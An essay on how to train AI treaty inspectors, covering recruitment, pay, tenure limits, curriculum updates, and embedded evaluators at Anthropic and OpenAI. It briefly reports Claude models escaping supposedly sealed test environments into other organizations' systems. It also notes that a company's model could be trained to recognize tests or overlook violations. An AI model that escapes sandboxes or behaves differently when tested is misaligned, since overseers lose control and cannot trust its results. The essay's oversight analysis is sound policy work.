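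An agency that hired only people with experience at leading AI companies would draw most of its staff from a few countries. Other states might then see it as belonging to the powers it was supposed to inspect. The IAEA's traineeship for people from states with little or no nuclear industry is one model for recruiting more widely. *Rehiring of Inspectors* (OPCW, 2024) mentions a similar Associate Programme at the OPCW, open to potential inspectors from states with little or no chemical industry to declare.

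An AI traineeship could last ten months, like the IAEA's, and prepare people for the common course. If the agency hired 14 inspectors a year and reserved four of those places for former trainees, the former trainees would eventually make up about 29 percent of its inspectors, provided they stayed as long as the others. They should have to pass the same test as other recruits.

These inspectors could serve as the neutral party in a dispute like the one over Lantern's three withheld jobs. But a country with no large data centers can't give its inspectors much practice when they go home. Companies might also treat trainees as a security risk and let them see less than their colleagues. The agency would have to agree on trainees' access with its hosts before offering anyone a place.

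### What inspectors and engineers earn

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The organizations' own figures fit the inspector range. In 2024 the IAEA offered new inspectors about $102,000 a year, made up of a base salary of $64,121 and an adjustment of $38,344 for living in Vienna. OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, a notice from the same year for experienced team leaders, gives an estimated $9,962 a month, or about $120,000 a year.

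The IAEA salary is tax-free, though, and comes with a rental subsidy, help with school fees and other benefits, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks.

The range for industry is plausible too. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that this was the average across about 4,000 employees in 2025, and that many salaries start above $200,000. A few very large awards can inflate an average, and shares may lose value before employees can sell them. Even so, a typical inspector's salary would be less than a tenth of the average stock award.

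The UK institute pays more than the normal civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles pay, from £74,605 to £145,000. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $85,000 to $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The institute also offers researchers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to influence government policy. Its salaries are still far below OpenAI's, so it must be attracting people willing to give up a lot of money.

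An agency with 100 inspectors paid $110,000 each would spend $11 million a year on salaries. Giving all of them OpenAI's average stock award in cash would add $150 million. But few inspectors need experience training large models. If the agency paid 20 specialists $400,000 each and the other 80 inspectors the normal salary, the total would be $16.8 million. The specialists would still earn less than the bottom of the industry range, and some of their colleagues would resent them. Even so, paying specialists more seems a better use of money than giving everyone a small raise, which would be unlikely to attract the specialists.

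### What the seven-year limit costs

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives a "brain drain". The OPCW's own documents support this. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms, 21 of them team leaders. In 2025 the secretariat reported that the limit was still making it hard to maintain the right mix of specialties, train inspectors and pass on knowledge.

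The seven-year limit was probably only one cause. With 100 inspectors and steady hiring, it would remove about 14 people a year. The OPCW lost two and a half times as many in 2023, so it had probably hired in waves. The pandemic had also left junior inspectors with fewer chances to gain experience, just when the organization needed them to replace team leaders.

IAEA staff are less permanent than a comparison with the OPCW suggests. Professional staff usually start on three-year contracts and can normally stay for at most seven years, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*. The agency makes exceptions, and a review by the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012) asked it to be more transparent about how it granted long-term appointments. It is unclear how many inspectors stay beyond seven years.

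The IAEA says rotation returns nationals to their member states with new expertise and gives the agency a steady supply of people with fresh knowledge. According to a Japanese paper on tenure rules at international organizations, tenure limits are also thought to prevent bloated staffs and rigid habits, though with some loss of continuity. The argument for fresh knowledge is stronger in AI than in chemistry. Someone who left an AI company seven years ago may understand inspections very well but have little idea what a normal training log looks like now.

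However, with shorter terms, an agency has to recruit and train more people. The number of recruits it needs each year is its total staff divided by the mean length of service. The table assumes 100 inspectors, steady hiring, nine months of training and the same length of service for everyone.

| Years of service | Recruits a year | Share of the term spent in training | Inspectors in training at any time | Inspectors with over two years at the agency |
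|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 25% | 25 | 33 |
| 5 | 20 | 15% | 15 | 60 |
| 7 | 14 | 11% | 11 | 71 |

With three-year terms, a quarter of each inspector's term passes before the first inspection, so only 75 of the 100 are available for work. To have 100 trained inspectors, the agency would need to employ 133 and hire about 44 a year. With seven-year terms, it would need to employ 112 and hire 16 a year. These figures assume that nobody fails the test or leaves early. The IAEA's six-month program would take only a sixth of a three-year term, so it might be worth moving some specialist training to later in an inspector's service.

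A mix of long and short terms might work best. If 70 inspectors served for seven years and 30 specialists from industry served for three, the agency would need to recruit ten of each a year. The long-serving inspectors could lead teams and teach, while the specialists would bring recent knowledge of AI training methods and hardware.

Specialists on three-year terms would soon be looking for another job, perhaps at a company they were inspecting. This is the most serious objection to rotation in AI, because a promise of future employment is hard to detect and could be worth millions. The agency could ban specialists from working for inspected companies for a year after they leave, and pay them for that year. If ten specialists left each year, each on a salary of $400,000, this would cost $4 million a year. A one-year ban might be too short to remove the temptation, but a much longer one would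 discourage people from applying.

The OPCW has been relaxing its limit for more than a decade. Since 2014 its member states have allowed it to rehire former inspectors, now for up to three years and only if no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may fill at most 20 percent of inspector posts, and their duties include coaching and passing on knowledge. A further decision, OPCW (2025), lets former staff return once for another seven years, normally after a break of at least three years. No more than 20 people may serve under this decision at a time.

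The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) says some states had opposed broader rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. An AI agency would face the same conflict because its first experienced inspectors would probably come mostly from countries with an AI industry.

### Keeping up with new chips and models

The CTBTO took four years to prepare the Jordan exercise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so two to eight cycles would pass during a preparation that long. They point out that the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 protocols still largely hold because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. The OPCW's experience is therefore more useful for learning how to run a training program than how to rewrite one as the technology changes.

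Some of what an AI inspector learns goes out of date faster than the rest. A course on random sampling or interviewing witnesses should last for years. Estimates of a chip's power use need revising for each new chip, and tests of dangerous capabilities may need revising for each new model. If the agency kept these subjects in separate modules, it could replace one without revising the whole curriculum.

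A short module on a new chip might take two or three days, but the people best qualified to write it would work for the chip's maker and might leave out weaknesses that a cheating operator could use. The agency should have someone outside that company try to defeat the checks in the module before it teaches them. Frequent modules also take people away from inspections. If each of 100 inspectors spent four of 46 working weeks a year on training, the agency would lose the equivalent of nearly nine full-time inspectors.

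Small exercises would show whether inspectors could use what they had learned. The agency could hold one every three months, using recorded data from a recent cluster, and still stage a full simulation every two or three years. But inspectors could become very good at isolated tasks while rarely practicing the whole inspection together. Exercise writers can also fall into habits, such as always scheduling the undeclared job for a Sunday night, and inspectors would learn to look for it there after a few rounds.

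Requalification would catch people who had fallen behind. The OPCW already does this for some skills. In the year to mid-2025, two of its analytical chemists recertified to remain operational, and four inspectors took recertification training in ultrasound and X-ray testing. An AI agency might require a test every year in the subjects that change fastest. Even with the 60-file test, about three of every 100 highly competent inspectors would fail by bad luck, so anyone who fails should get a second attempt. More worryingly, the agency might quietly lower the pass mark when short of staff.

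Secondments would let inspectors spend a few months at a government institute, a cloud company or an AI company. They would see current equipment in use, which they could not do in a classroom. They might also make friends, learn trade secrets and start to see inspections from the company's side. An inspector who had worked at one company could accidentally reveal its methods to another by asking a well-informed question. Secondments to government institutes and universities carry less of this risk, but they may offer less experience of large training runs.

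Experts on call would stay current through their regular jobs, as the CTBTO's surrogate inspectors do. In AI, that job would often be at an inspected company or one of its rivals. States could bar such people, but would then lose many of the experts they wanted. The OPCW's experience isn't encouraging either. CBW Events reports a suggestion at a review conference of the chemical weapons treaty that using non-permanent staff for inspections was "not optimum", and adds that the cost of training people who can't stay was not explored.

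Getting visas would also be a problem. In May 2025, 49 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not arranged the two-year visas that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for inspectors. An AI treaty that gave inspectors 24 hours to enter a data center would depend on similar arrangements, which would be harder to maintain for a large and changing list of outside experts.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside systems, to search the company's data for possible violations. This could save inspectors an enormous amount of reading, but it is hard to know what the system has missed.

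Suppose it reads a million internal messages and flags 1,000. Inspectors read 300 of the others, chosen at random, and find nothing suspicious. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be 95 percent sure that less than 1 percent of the unflagged messages are suspicious, but that could still mean almost 10,000 messages.

A better check would be to hide known violations in a copy of the data and count how many the system finds. But if the system uses the inspected company's model, the company could have trained it to overlook particular topics or to recognize a test. Inspectors should therefore not rely on that model alone to read the data. They could also run an openly available model on their own offline computers and compare the two models' results.

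This precaution would also limit what the tool could do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organizations' systems. Inspectors would also have to read some logs without the tool, or they would gradually lose the ability to tell when it was wrong.

### Where people can practice now

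Government institutes are probably the best existing places to learn to evaluate models. The UK institute gets several models before their release and tests whether people can defeat their safeguards. The government pays the institute's staff, so their income doesn't depend on AI companies. However, they learn little about counting chips, and they usually work with companies that want their help.

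The closest thing AI has to resident inspectors began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

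Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started working inside the company. They have desks, company laptops and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

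METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove passages only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. These arrangements are useful precedents for managed access.

METR is so far the only organization at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level make narrower checks and need permission to publish.

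OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they don't give evaluators the same access as employees.

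Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, Balesni claims that former colleagues are afraid to speak, which suggests that inspectors should practice interviewing people who may fear for their jobs.

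Payment and other business ties create another conflict of interest. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is a nonprofit, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. This would make them more independent but limit how many people they can send.

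The teams are small for the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Both he and Anthropic compare the teams with the rotating groups of examiners that regulators keep inside large banks.

METR's team at Anthropic and the four teams at OpenAI could still train a useful number of inspectors. If each team took one trainee for four months at a time, they would have room for 15 a year, which is about the yearly intake for an agency with seven-year terms. The published accounts of the agreements mention no places for trainees, and the companies would have to agree to give another outsider access to their secrets.

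State laws may create more of this work in the United States. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, and California plans a registry of auditors. An international agency could use the registry mainly as a list of people to recruit, if someone had checked their qualifications. The audits could offer regular practice, though not in time for a first class in 2027.

### How a company audit differs from an inspection

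Company auditors and AI inspectors would do much of the same daily work, such as reading logs, interviewing engineers, arguing about access and explaining what they couldn't check. METR's arrangement at Anthropic also resembles the "whole-lab inspection" that Choussat and Khoja propose. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate on overseeing their own AI companies first. It also seems sensible for inspectors to train on national audits first, since a national auditor can make mistakes without causing a diplomatic crisis.

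But evaluators and treaty inspectors answer different questions. Evaluators ask whether a model is dangerous or whether a company's safeguards are adequate, often with no agreed standard for the answer. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the settings in which researchers tested it. A treaty inspector might have an easier question, such as whether a cluster carried out more computation than its operator declared, but would have to convince a council that includes the accused state's allies.

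Auditors also enter with the company's agreement, under terms it helped to write, and that voluntary arrangement can end. Inspectors would have a right of access under the treaty, which matters most when the host has something to hide. An auditor can usually assume that the electricity company's records are genuine and that the building next door belongs to someone else, but an inspector could not safely assume either if a state were behind the violation.

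An embedded evaluator gets little practice in checking such assumptions, drawing random samples of hardware, or guarding seals. Inspectors who trained inside companies would need exercises with a hostile government before they inspected a state. The United States and China could arrange such an exercise through the dialogue on AI they agreed to in September 2026. Each country could send a few trainees to inspect a rented cluster in the other, where the hosts would have instructions to obstruct them by every lawful means.
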